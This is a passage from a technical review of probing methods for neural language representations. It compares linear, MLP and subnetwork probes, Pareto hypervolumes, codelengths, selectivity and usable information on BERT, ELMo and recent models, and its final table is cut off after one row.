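Random vectors and one-hot encodings, in the last two columns, both contain only the word's identity, yet random vectors scored higher in every language. Training can adjust the one-hot vectors, which probably helps the probe memorise shuffled heads and so makes it count as more complex. In English, the gap between them is 0.07, compared with 0.01 between fastText and random vectors. Differences of a few hundredths are therefore weak evidence about what a representation contains.

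The argument for harder tasks is convincing when the aim is to compare BERT with lists of words. But a parser is a much more elaborate probe than a single matrix, so it has more ways to solve the task on its own. A harder task also can't replace an easy one when the researcher wants to know about parts of speech specifically. The researcher can then keep the easy task and test the probe on words that a dictionary mislabels or doesn't contain.

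### Linear and MLP probes on current models

Nearly flat frontiers are still common. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) studied whether language models represent students' mistakes in mathematics. They showed six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters a school question and a wrong answer, and trained probes to identify the misconception behind the answer, such as the belief that multiplying two negative numbers gives a negative one. They also tried the question without the answer, which makes 12 combinations of model and prompt.

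They compared linear probes with MLPs that had 128 hidden units. For Llama-3.1-8B and 23 misconceptions, the linear probe has 94,208 weights and the MLP has 527,232, excluding biases. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which averages over the classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A second task was to identify the mathematical concept a question requires.

| Task | Examples | Linear probes | MLP minus linear |
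|---|---|---|---|
| 23 misconceptions | 565 | 0.31 to 0.39 | −0.024 to +0.012 |
| 25 concepts | 15,384 | 0.73 to 0.80 | +0.007 to +0.032 |

On misconceptions, the linear probe scored higher than the MLP in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it dominates the MLP there when complexity is measured by weight count. But the standard deviation of these scores across data splits was as high as 0.09, so the result is best read as a tie. On concepts, the MLP scored higher in all 12 combinations, so both probes are on the frontier. The MLP may have benefited from having 27 times as many examples as on misconceptions. Kavuri and colleagues point out that a larger probe is more likely to overfit with only 565 examples. The frontier could therefore be flat on a small dataset but rise on a larger one.

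Results are similar in medical question answering. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), MLPs improved the AUROC for telling true statements from false ones by 0.023 to 0.037 on average, depending on the evaluation, but only one of 16 conditions showed a clear gain. *MedProb* (2026) reports average accuracies of 81.3% for linear probes and 80.9% for MLPs on one vision-language model, and 81.4% and 81.6% on another. On the second model, though, macro-F1 was 82.3% with the linear probe and 71.3% with the MLP, so how the two probes compare depends on which metric is on the vertical axis.

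Where the probe reads the model can also matter. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) compared linear probes on three models with MLPs that had one or three hidden layers of 256 units. On the sentiment of film reviews, all three types of probe scored within a point of one another when they read the last token of the prompt. On spam messages, the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.1% at the prompt, and the MLP with one hidden layer scored 99.0%. After the model had generated 20 more tokens, the linear probe scored 91.1% and the MLP 97.1%.

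When an MLP probe is more accurate than a linear one, the network doesn't necessarily hold the property in a nonlinear form, because the MLP may be computing it from the raw input. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example. It probes a network called PatchTST for properties such as the variance of a short stretch of a time series. PatchTST's first layer only multiplies the 16 values in each stretch by a matrix, without losing any of them. MLP probes were already about as accurate at this layer as at any later one, since they could recover the values and calculate the variance themselves. Linear probes started at 30% to 42% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%, and gained 2.9 to 34.5 points at the feed-forward layers that come after it. The MLP's extra accuracy here comes from the probe, so the linear probe better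 shows what the network adds.

### Subnetwork probes and a common scale in bits

A frontier can also compare different kinds of probe if they share a measure of complexity. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used bits as the shared measure. They searched for a part of BERT that already does the task, instead of adding an MLP on top. Their probe sets some of BERT's weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

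Gradient descent can't choose directly between keeping a weight and removing it, so each weight has a mask $z$ that can take values between 0 and 1. Training adjusts a number $\theta$ that makes high values of the mask more or less likely:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \theta\Big)\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big).$$

Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The second formula stretches the range of $s$ slightly and then clips it to between 0 and 1, so the mask is exactly 0 when $s$ is below about 0.08 and exactly 1 when $s$ is above about 0.92. A penalty on the expected share of nonzero masks pushes the probe to remove as much as possible.

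Cao and colleagues varied the complexity by letting several weights share a mask. They counted 72 matrices in BERT, each with 768 rows and columns, and one bit per mask. One mask per matrix takes 72 bits, one per neuron takes 55,296, and one per weight takes over 42 million. They compared these probes with MLPs whose hidden layer had a rank between 1 and 768. An MLP of rank $r$ has $1{,}536r$ weights, and they counted between 1 and 32 bits for each.

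The subnetwork probes were more accurate than the MLPs at every complexity, on part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing and finding names in text. On tagging and parsing they still had high accuracy with 72 bits, while the accuracy of the MLPs dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. The 20,000 figure must be based on one bit per weight, because at 32 bits per weight even an MLP of rank 1 needs 49,152 bits.

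As a control, Cao and colleagues also probed two BERT models with random weights, one that kept its trained word embeddings and one that was random throughout. They used one mask per neuron and the full-rank MLP for these tests. A good probe should score high on the trained model and low on the random ones.

| Task and probe | Trained BERT | Random above the embeddings | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
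| Tagging, subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Tagging, MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing, subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing, MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names, subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names, MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

They conclude that subnetwork probes are less able to learn parsing and names by themselves. The table strongly supports this only for names, and only on the fully random model. When the embeddings were intact, the two probes were within 1.3 points of each other on every task. The subnetwork probe's advantage on the trained model is much clearer, especially for parsing.

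### Whether one bit per mask is a fair price

The subnetwork probe and the MLP probe both rely on BERT, since the MLP reads representations that BERT has computed. In both cases the pretrained network is what the researcher wants to study, so it shouldn't count toward the probe's complexity.

The number of masks is also a reasonable limit on memorisation. The masks in a probe with 72 of them can store at most 72 bits about the training labels, whereas a table of random tags for 40,000 words would need around 160,000 bits. If the probe tags well, the masks can't be storing such a table.

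Masks can change the calculation inside BERT, which an ordinary probe can't do. An MLP reads BERT's output and has to build any further calculation from its own weights, whereas a single mask bit can switch off a matrix with 589,824 trained weights. An MLP might need thousands of weights to reproduce the effect of that one bit from the original output. As with features from a sparse autoencoder, a low count of mask bits measures simplicity relative to a large trained model. It doesn't show that BERT performs the task in normal use, when all its matrices are active. With enough masks, choosing them becomes a way of training, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which masks alone adapted an image classifier to new tasks.

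The count also omits the weights of the trained classification layer at the end of both kinds of probe. With the 17 universal part-of-speech tags, this layer has $17 \times 768 = 13{,}056$ weights and is a linear probe in its own right. At one bit per weight, including it would raise the complexity of the smallest subnetwork probe from 72 bits to 13,128, and that of the MLP from about 20,000 to 33,000. The subnetwork probe would still dominate, because adding the same amount to both doesn't change their order, but the MLP would be 2.5 times as complex instead of nearly 280 times.

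An MLP can also be encoded in less than one bit per weight. Voita and Titov's variational code used about 87,000 bits to send both a probe with 2,069,000 weights and all the labels, which is less than 0.05 bits per weight. A code of this kind would probably reduce the measured complexity of the MLPs in Cao and colleagues' comparison. It is unlikely to bring them down to 72 bits, but nobody has measured how much of the gap would remain.

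## Whether different measures rank representations alike

Researchers mostly use probes to compare representations, so the choice of complexity measure matters most when it changes which representation ranks higher. This could easily happen, because two measures can order the same probes differently. For example, if one probe's matrix has rank 1 and nuclear norm 10, and another's has rank 2 and nuclear norm 7, the first probe is simpler by rank but more complex by nuclear norm. Several published tables have enough data to check how often such differences change the ranking of representations.

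### Hypervolumes under three measures

Pimentel and colleagues give hypervolumes for BERT, fastText, one-hot encodings and random vectors on two tasks in five languages, ten comparisons in all. They calculated each hypervolume three times, with the nuclear norm, the rank or label-shuffled complexity on the horizontal axis. They don't count how often the three measures put the representations in the same order, so the orders and counts here are new calculations from their values, which are given to two decimals.

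The table lists the representations from highest to lowest hypervolume. B is BERT, F is fastText, O is one-hot, R is random, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| Task and language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, Basque | F B O R | B F O R | B F R O |
| Part of speech, English | B F O R | B F O R | B F O=R |
| Part of speech, Finnish | F B O R | B F O R | B=F R O |
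| Part of speech, Marathi | B F O R | B F O R | F R B O |
| Part of speech, Turkish | F B O R | F B O R | F B R O |
| Arc labels, Basque | B F O R | B F O R | B F R O |
| Arc labels, English | B F O R | B F O R | B F O R |
| Arc labels, Finnish | B=F O R | B F O R | B F O R |
| Arc labels, Marathi | B F O R | B F O R | B=F R O |
| Arc labels, Turkish | B F O R | B F O R | B F R O |

The nuclear norm and the rank put the representations in the same order in seven of the ten comparisons. They differ on part-of-speech labelling in Basque and Finnish, where fastText is ahead of BERT under the norm but behind it under the rank. In the remaining comparison, BERT and fastText tie under the norm. All three measures give the same order without ties only for English arc labels.

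Each comparison contains six pairs of representations, so there are 60 pairs in all:

| Measures | Same order | Opposite order | Tie under one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm and rank | 57 | 2 | 1 |
| Norm and shuffled labels | 46 | 10 | 4 |
| Rank and shuffled labels | 48 | 9 | 3 |

The close agreement between norm and rank is less impressive than it looks, because much of the area under the frontier is the same for both measures. Both sets of probes are linear, and both include probes with no constraint. Once a frontier flattens out, its height is therefore the best accuracy a linear probe can reach, whichever measure is on the horizontal axis.

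Shuffled labels differ from norm and rank mainly in how they order one-hot encodings and random vectors. Norm and rank always put one-hot encodings higher, while shuffled labels reverse this in seven comparisons. As on parsing, the likely cause is that training can adjust the one-hot vectors but not the random ones. Trainable vectors help a linear probe sort thousands of words into arbitrary groups, which it can't do when the words are randomly placed, but they probably count against a probe when complexity is measured by its ability to memorise. The reversal therefore reflects how the researchers trained the baselines rather than what the representations contain.

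The type of probe also changed along with the measure. The norm and rank results come from linear probes, and the shuffled-label results come mostly from MLPs. An MLP can separate frozen random vectors much better than a linear probe can, which would raise the random vectors' score whichever complexity measure is used. Measuring the shuffled-label complexity of the linear probes as well would separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the probe type.

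On Marathi part-of-speech tagging, BERT leads fastText by 0.02 when complexity is measured by the norm and by 0.04 when it is measured by the rank. With shuffled labels, BERT trails fastText by 0.07 and scores lower than even random vectors. The one-hot vectors can't explain this result. More likely causes are the small training set and BERT's context-dependent vectors, which make shuffled labels easier to memorise.

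These results also bear on the claim in *Pareto Probing* that fastText encodes more about parts of speech than BERT does. One-hot encodings alone can't dominate BERT at every norm, but fastText could in three languages where its hypervolume is higher than BERT's: Basque (0.86 against 0.85), Finnish (0.90 against 0.86) and Turkish (0.88 against 0.84). But under the rank, BERT has a higher hypervolume than either of them in Basque and Finnish, so neither can dominate it there alone. fastText leads under all three measures only in Turkish, and its lead shrinks from 0.04 under the norm to 0.01 under the rank.

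The table has no error bars and each hypervolume comes from one set of 50 probes, so it's hard to tell which of these differences are real. The Basque disagreement involves gaps of 0.01 and 0.02, which another set of probes might easily reverse. The Finnish one involves gaps of 0.04 and 0.02 and is a little harder to dismiss.

The English results include two more contextual models, ALBERT and RoBERTa. ALBERT leads on both tasks under every measure, including the stricter version of the shuffling test that also randomises word order. RoBERTa's position depends more on the measure. On arc labels, it is level with BERT under the rank (0.85 each) but well behind under the norm (0.79 against 0.87). This may be because RoBERTa's vectors vary less along the directions that matter for the task, so a probe needs larger weights to use them, which raises the norm but not the rank.

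### Two layers of ELMo

Hewitt and Liang, Voita and Titov, and Whitney and colleagues all report part-of-speech tagging results for the first and second LSTM layers of ELMo, but with very different measures. The table combines their figures. The last two rows use a target loss of 0.1 nats.

| Measure | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Linear | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
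| Selectivity | Linear | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Variational codelength | MLP | 85 kbits | 103 kbits | 1 |
| Online codelength | MLP | 96 kbits | 115 kbits | 1 |
| ε sample complexity | MLP | 237,967 | 474,838 | 1 |
| Surplus description length | MLP | 2,765 nats | 7,070 nats | 1 |

Only selectivity ranks layer 2 first. The difference between linear probes and MLPs doesn't explain this. Voita and Titov measured accuracy and online codelength with the same kind of MLP on the same data, and their accuracies on real and random tags imply selectivities of 5.6 for layer 1 and 7.9 for layer 2.

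Selectivity and codelength disagree because selectivity subtracts the score on random tags. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 points on the random ones, so selectivity rises by 5.4. Codelength would also favor layer 2 if researchers measured it relative to a control. The random tags take 515 kbits at layer 1 and 717 at layer 2, and the real tags take 419 kbits less than that at layer 1 and 602 less at layer 2. The disagreement therefore comes from subtracting the control, and it would remain if everyone measured bits instead of accuracy.

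Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 identify the word more easily and use this to predict its tag, whereas probes on layer 2 have to rely more on what ELMo learned about grammar. The random-tag results support the claim about layer 1. But parts of speech aren't easier to read from a layer just because words are harder to identify there. The measures that use only the real task are the relevant ones for judging where a probe can read parts of speech most easily, and they all favour layer 1. Selectivity is more useful for judging how far memorised words could explain the result.

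Selectivity doesn't always favour layer 2 either. In Hewitt and Liang's table, the simplest probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2 when finding the word that each word depends on. Yet they write that layer 2's advantage is consistent across all probes and both of their tasks.

The five measures that favour layer 1 aren't independent evidence, because online codelength, sample complexity and surplus description length are all computed from a loss–data curve. If one representation's curve lies below another's at every number of examples, the first must do at least as well on all three, whatever the target or the amount of data. Whitney and colleagues report a lower loss for layer 1 both at 461 examples (0.74 against 0.87) and at 474,838 (0.08 against 0.09), so we should expect the measures to agree.

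The curves for layer 0 (ELMo's input word vectors) and layer 1 do seem to cross. With 461 examples, layer 0 ranks first by online codelength, at 885 nats against 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 examples, it has by far the longest code, at about 92,400 nats against 52,600 for layer 1. At 461 examples, layer 1 already has a very slightly lower loss than layer 0 (0.74 against 0.75) despite its longer code, as in the parity example.

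The sample complexities of layers 1 and 2 differ by almost exactly a factor of two, probably because of the spacing of the dataset sizes that Whitney and colleagues tried. If so, layer 1 reached the target between about 119,000 and 238,000 examples and layer 2 between about 238,000 and 475,000, so the true ratio could be anything from just over 1 to 4.

Accuracy is the least stable of the measures here. When Voita and Titov repeated their experiment with five random seeds, the MLP scored higher on layer 1 than on layer 2 with one seed (97.48% and 97.31%) but lower with another (97.38% and 97.48%). These gaps are about 100 and 60 of the 56,684 test words. The codelengths differed clearly between layers with every seed.

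### Where the variational and online codes disagree

Voita and Titov's two codes agree on the tagging data, but they order the representations differently on three of the paper's seven tasks from other datasets, although Voita and Titov conclude that the codes agree. The three tasks are labelling names by type (such as people or places), identifying the relation between two marked words, and deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Each cell gives the variational codelength and then the online one, in kbits.

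| ELMo layer | Names | Relations | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 / 40 | 11.5 / 15.9 | 57.4 / 60 |
| 1 | 27 / 27 | 8.0 / 8.8 | 50.3 / 51 |
| 2 | 30 / 26 | 8.4 / 8.6 | 56.8 / 55 |
| 2, with random weights | 34 / 35 | 9.7 / 11.7 | 54.3 / 65 |

For names and relations, layer 1 has the shorter variational code and layer 2 the shorter online code, but the differences are small. For names, the online codes compress the labels by nearly equal factors, 19.8 and 19.9, while layer 1's advantage under the variational code is about 9%. For relations, the gaps are 5% in one direction and 2% in the other.

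The coreference result is more serious. Under the online code, the trained layer 2 needs 10 kbits less than the version with random weights, but under the variational code it needs 2.5 kbits more. Judging by the variational code alone, training would seem to have made this layer worse for the task. Accuracy agrees with the online code, at 92.2% for the trained layer and 90.4% for the random one.

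Some of the paper's general statements are therefore too strong. Voita and Titov write that layer 2 does worse than layer 1 on every task, but this isn't true of the online codes for names and relations. They also write that even a randomly weighted layer beats layer 0 under both codes, but the online code for coreference shows the opposite (65 against 60). Their preprint has the same figures, so these errors weren't introduced at publication.

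There is a situation in which the two codes must agree exactly. Suppose Alice and Bob share a prior $\alpha$ over the probe's weights and predict each label by averaging over all possible weights, giving more influence to those that predicted the earlier labels well. The total cost is the *Bayesian codelength*:

$$L_{\text{Bayes}} = -\log_2 \int \alpha(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)\, d\theta.$$

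This is an online code, because the product rule of probability splits it into one prediction per label. The variational code is never shorter:

$$L_{\text{var}} = L_{\text{Bayes}} + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \text{posterior}),$$

where the posterior is the exact distribution over the weights once all the labels are known. If $\beta$ equals the posterior, the last term is zero and the codes are identical.

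In practice, neither code meets these conditions. The weights are independent under Voita and Titov's $\beta$, unlike under the true posterior. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore describes the variational codelength as an upper bound. Voita and Titov's online code uses one trained set of weights instead of an average, and updates it only ten times. The gap between the two codes can therefore differ from one representation to another.

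A weaker guarantee holds for large samples. Li, Bornschein and Hutter explain that a *universal* code stays within a term proportional to $\log n$ of the best codelength that any fixed weights in the family could achieve. The excess per label therefore shrinks towards zero, so two universal codes for the same probe family must eventually rank two representations the same way if the lowest loss the family can reach differs between them. But this guarantee is of little use for the relations task, where the probe has far more weights than there are training examples (6,851).

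Let $\Delta$ be a representation's variational codelength minus its online codelength. On any finite dataset, the two codes put a pair of representations in the same order if their values of $\Delta$ differ by less than their variational codelengths do. On the original tagging data, $\Delta$ is −10, −11 and −12 kbits for the three layers, while their variational codelengths are at least 18 kbits apart, so the orders match. On coreference, the condition fails for the trained layer 2 and the random one. Their values of $\Delta$ are 1.8 and −10.7 kbits, a difference of 12.5 kbits, while their variational codelengths differ by 2.5 kbits.

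On all seven tasks, the variational code shows a smaller relative difference between trained and random layers than the online code does. When the probe labels the roles of phrases in a sentence, for example, the random layer 1 needs 34% more bits than the trained one under the variational code and 72% more under the online code. The coreference reversal looks like an extreme case of this pattern. A likely reason is that a trained network mainly helps a probe learn from few examples, which shortens the early blocks of an online code. The variational training method may also be a cause, and Voita and Titov's test with five seeds didn't cover these tasks.

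### Combining several probes in one code

Li and colleagues use readout model switching, which averages the predictions of several probes so that a codelength depends less on the choice of probe.

Alice and Bob train $K$ probes in parallel and give each a weight, starting at $1/K$. The procedure for each label is:

1. Every probe $k$ gives the possible labels probabilities $p_k$.
2. Alice encodes the correct label with the weighted average, at a cost of $-\log_2 \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y_t \mid h_t)$ bits.
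3. Both multiply each weight by the probability that its probe gave to the correct label, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. They take a share $\alpha_t$ of the total weight and divide it equally among all the probes.
5. They train every probe on the new label and on a sample of earlier ones.

Suppose two probes start with weights of 0.5 and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct label. The weighted average is 0.6, so encoding the label takes 0.74 bits. The weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and with $\alpha_t = 0.1$ the redistribution changes them to 0.725 and 0.275. If the first probe then assigns 0.5 to the next correct label and the second assigns 0.9, the weighted average is 0.61 and encoding it takes 0.71 bits.

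Step 4 allows switching. Without it, a probe that did badly on the first thousand labels would have almost no weight left and would take a long time to recover, even if it had become the best. Li and colleagues found much longer codes when they left this step out. They set $\alpha_t = (m-1)/t$, so switching gets rarer as the data grows, and $m-1$ is roughly the expected number of switches.

The flexibility costs little. Compared with someone who knew in advance which probe to use at each point, the extra cost is at most about

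$$m \log_2 K + (m-1)\log_2 \frac{N}{m-1} \text{ bits}$$

for $N$ labels and $m-1$ switches. With eight probes, one switch and the 950,028 training words of the tagging data, this is 26 bits, which is negligible next to a codelength of 96 kbits. This part of the bound holds for any probes. The rest of their theorem limits how much each probe loses by having to learn its weights, and it assumes a class of simple statistical models that excludes neural networks, as they acknowledge.

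Li and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with two based on accuracy. They tested six image representations on 19 datasets. The representations came from two architectures trained with different objectives. The table gives each representation's average position, where 1 is the best.

| Training method and architecture | Linear probe accuracy | Best MLP accuracy | Switching code |
|---|---|---|---|
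| DINO, transformer | 2.26 | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| BYOL, convolutional | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.53 |
| MAE, transformer | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.79 |
| Supervised, transformer | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.16 |
| SimCLR, convolutional | 4.53 | 4.63 | 4.21 |
| Supervised, convolutional | 3.82 | 4.45 | 4.42 |

The first two places are the same in every column. The supervised convolutional network comes third by linear accuracy and last by codelength. But by Li and colleagues' test, average ranks must differ by at least 1.894 to be significantly different, and none of the pairs that change order differ by nearly that much.

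The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of measure. Ranked by switching code, MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, comes last of the six on ordinary photographs but second on tasks such as counting objects or estimating distances. Between the three columns of the table, its rank never changes by more than one place.

In a second comparison, with 12 representations of different sizes, the largest MAE network came first by MLP accuracy but third by both linear accuracy and codelength. Codelength also reflects performance on small samples, so it penalizes a representation that needs a large probe and plenty of data. These differences were not significant either.

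### Evidence from current models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to rank current language models by two or more of hypervolume, codelength and sample complexity. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on how complex a probe should be, and many comparisons use accuracy alone. For example, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares parts of Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 by their average test accuracy.

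Selectivity is the main exception, though it sometimes agrees with ordinary scores. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared three late layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B in an experiment on step-by-step reasoning. Layer 27 was worse than layers 29 and 31 on 24 of the 25 tasks, and it was significantly worse by both AUROC and selectivity. Selectivity and the real score always rank two layers alike when the control score differs less between the layers than the real score does. With ELMo, the control score differed ten times as much as the real score, which is why the order reversed.

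Error and selectivity can also rank representations differently in newer work. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) predicts seven measures of a question's complexity, such as its length or the depth of its sentence structure. Probes on Glot500-m, a multilingual language model, had the lowest error on three measures, and fine-tuned models had the lowest on three others. But methods based on TF-IDF, which only counts and weights words, had the highest selectivity on four of the seven. This comparison is loose because it uses the best-performing language for each measure.

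Even when selectivity is the only measure, the ranking of representations can depend on the probe. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) tests whether probes can predict a German word's grammatical form from the last layer of several models. With linear probes, selectivity is higher for Goldfish, a model trained on German, than for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.645 vs. 0.599). With MLP probes, it is higher for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.604 vs. 0.585).

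A simpler reason accuracy and codelength can conflict is that only codelength penalizes overconfidence. In *Cosine Misleads*, a probe on one vision-language model chose the right answer out of four 66% of the time. Its average loss was 1.307 nats, slightly more than the 1.267 nats from ignoring the representation and using only how common each answer is. The representation therefore looks useful by accuracy but worthless by codelength. Dividing the probe's scores by a suitable constant would leave every answer unchanged and could remove much of the excess loss, so a researcher should check for overconfidence before concluding that the measures conflict over how useful the representation is.

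*What are They Thinking?* (2026) may come closest to an accuracy–complexity comparison on recent models. It reports accuracy for several probe sizes across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and also trains probes on random labels. Such experiments already provide most of the data needed to draw frontiers under two complexity measures, parameter count and memorisation, and to check whether both rank the models in the same order.

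## Whether a probe should be limited at all

The choice of complexity measure matters only if complexity should count against a probe. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex it is.

### The case against limits

Their argument starts with a definition. Researchers say that they want to know how much information a representation contains about a property such as part of speech. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues take this literally and equate it with mutual information,

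$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $T$ is the tag and $R$ is the representation. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about a word's tag, in bits, for someone who knows only how common each tag is. $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also has the representation and makes the best possible use of it.

The next premise is that any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity. Nobody knows the ideal predictions $p$, but a researcher can measure the average loss of a probe $q$ on new text, which is

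$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big].$$

The KL term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true distribution of $T$ given $R$. It is never negative, so $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ can't exceed the mutual information.

For a fixed representation, the probe affects only the KL term, so a probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. In English, the entropy of the tags is 3.61 bits and the best MLP on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, which means that BERT's representations contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A simpler probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would have shown only 3.11. A complexity limit helps only if it prevents overfitting, and the loss on new text already shows whether it does. (Strictly, the argument favours the probe with the lowest loss, which isn't always the most accurate one.)

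Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since a probe measures the information by learning the task. Zhu and Rudzicz also want to estimate mutual information, but they recommend choosing probes by comparison with a control instead of by loss alone. The bound does not justify this, because on a fixed representation the probe with the lowest loss always gives the estimate closest to the true mutual information.

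### Why every lossless representation ties

The *data-processing inequality* implies that a function of a sentence cannot contain more information about a tag than the sentence does. A lossless representation can be converted back into the sentence, so it cannot contain less information either. If BERT's representations are lossless, they therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the raw text.

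Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues accept this consequence and call the search for syntax in such representations "nonsensical" under their own definition. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because with perfect probes, the difference between BERT and the word alone is the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the tag. That amount depends on the language, so it would be the same for any other lossless network.

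They argue that the encoding is lossless because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector. Counting alone doesn't prove this, because fastText also turns sentences into real-valued vectors, yet it gives a word the same vector in every context. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved losslessness for decoder-only transformers, which don't include BERT.

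Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. For each of 11 languages, they trained 50 MLPs per representation and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. If BERT's vectors identify the word, the ideal loss with BERT can't be higher than 0.23, so apart from sampling error, at least 0.13 of the 0.36 bits came from the probe's mistakes. The experiment therefore measured how well an MLP could learn to use each representation from 37,769 Turkish words, which is different from mutual information.

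Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues recognise this problem and end by recommending that researchers study ease of extraction instead. They doubt that a probe's number of layers can measure it, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any function if that layer is wide enough. *Pareto Probing*, which has the same first author, agrees that researchers can learn nothing about a representation from accuracy alone, and proposes the frontier as a compromise.

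The argument itself is sound, so anyone who thinks that probing can reveal something about a network has to reject its definition of information.

### Information that a given probe family can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a different definition. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors and ask how much the best one gains from seeing the representation:

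$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R).$$

Here $f[R](T)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct tag, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss without the representation. $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is called *usable information*, or $\mathcal{V}$-information. The family $\mathcal{V}$ must allow a predictor to ignore its input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

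Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted message. Suppose someone encrypts a text with RSA, and the label is the text's topic. Unlimited computation could break the encryption, so the encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with the topic. But for a realistic family of text classifiers, the encrypted text has close to zero usable information. Decrypting the text greatly increases its usable information, so computation can create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information.

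For example, a representation might consist of two random bits, with a label that is 1 when they differ. The mutual information between the representation and the label is 1 bit. The best linear probe can only give both labels a probability of 0.5, so the usable information for linear probes is 0. An MLP with two hidden units can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information for such MLPs is 1 bit. If the network's next layer computes whether the bits differ, a linear probe on that layer can also use the full bit.

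In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to the dispute. A language model turns text into a form from which simple predictors can extract syntax, just as decryption lets them extract the topic. They point out that a unique integer for every sentence would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation, but would be far less useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing.

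### A complexity axis as a series of questions

If one family contains another, its best predictor is at least as good. For linear probes with rank caps of 1, 2, 3 and so on,

$$\mathcal{V}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{V}_2 \subseteq \mathcal{V}_3 \subseteq \dots \quad\text{implies}\quad H_{\mathcal{V}_1}(T \mid R) \ge H_{\mathcal{V}_2}(T \mid R) \ge H_{\mathcal{V}_3}(T \mid R) \ge \dots$$

Usable information then never falls as the cap rises, as long as every family of probes can match the overall tag frequencies without using the representation. Linear probes with a constant term can do this.

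Each point on the complexity axis corresponds to how much information a probe of a given complexity can use, such as a probe of rank 1 or rank 2. If the probe families eventually include every function, the value at the end of the axis is the mutual information, which is also the limit of a loss–data curve. This value is the same for all lossless representations of the same text, so their curves must meet at that end. The differences that interest researchers are all at lower complexity, where the argument against limiting probes doesn't apply.

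Capping a probe's rank, norm or width gives nested families, in which a looser cap allows every probe that a tighter one does, but capping parameter count across different architectures doesn't. Codelength and sample complexity also account for how many examples training needs to find a good probe, which usable information leaves out.

A limit also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, if all log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, an estimate from $N$ examples is within

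$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

of the true value with a probability of at least $1 - 2\delta$. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities. For a family flexible enough to fit any labels, this term stays large and the guarantee is worthless.

The choice of definition can also change what an experiment finds about a network. Under mutual information, the information a layer adds to the word equals the layer's information minus the word's, because the layer determines the word. This can fail with linear probes, because a layer may contain the word in a form they can't easily read. Hewitt and colleagues therefore compared two calculations on ELMo, using linear probes and 17 part-of-speech tags. One subtracts the usable information in layer 0, the input word vectors, from that in a later layer. The other gives the probe both layers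 and subtracts what layer 0 provides alone.

| Calculation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Later layer alone, minus layer 0 | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits |
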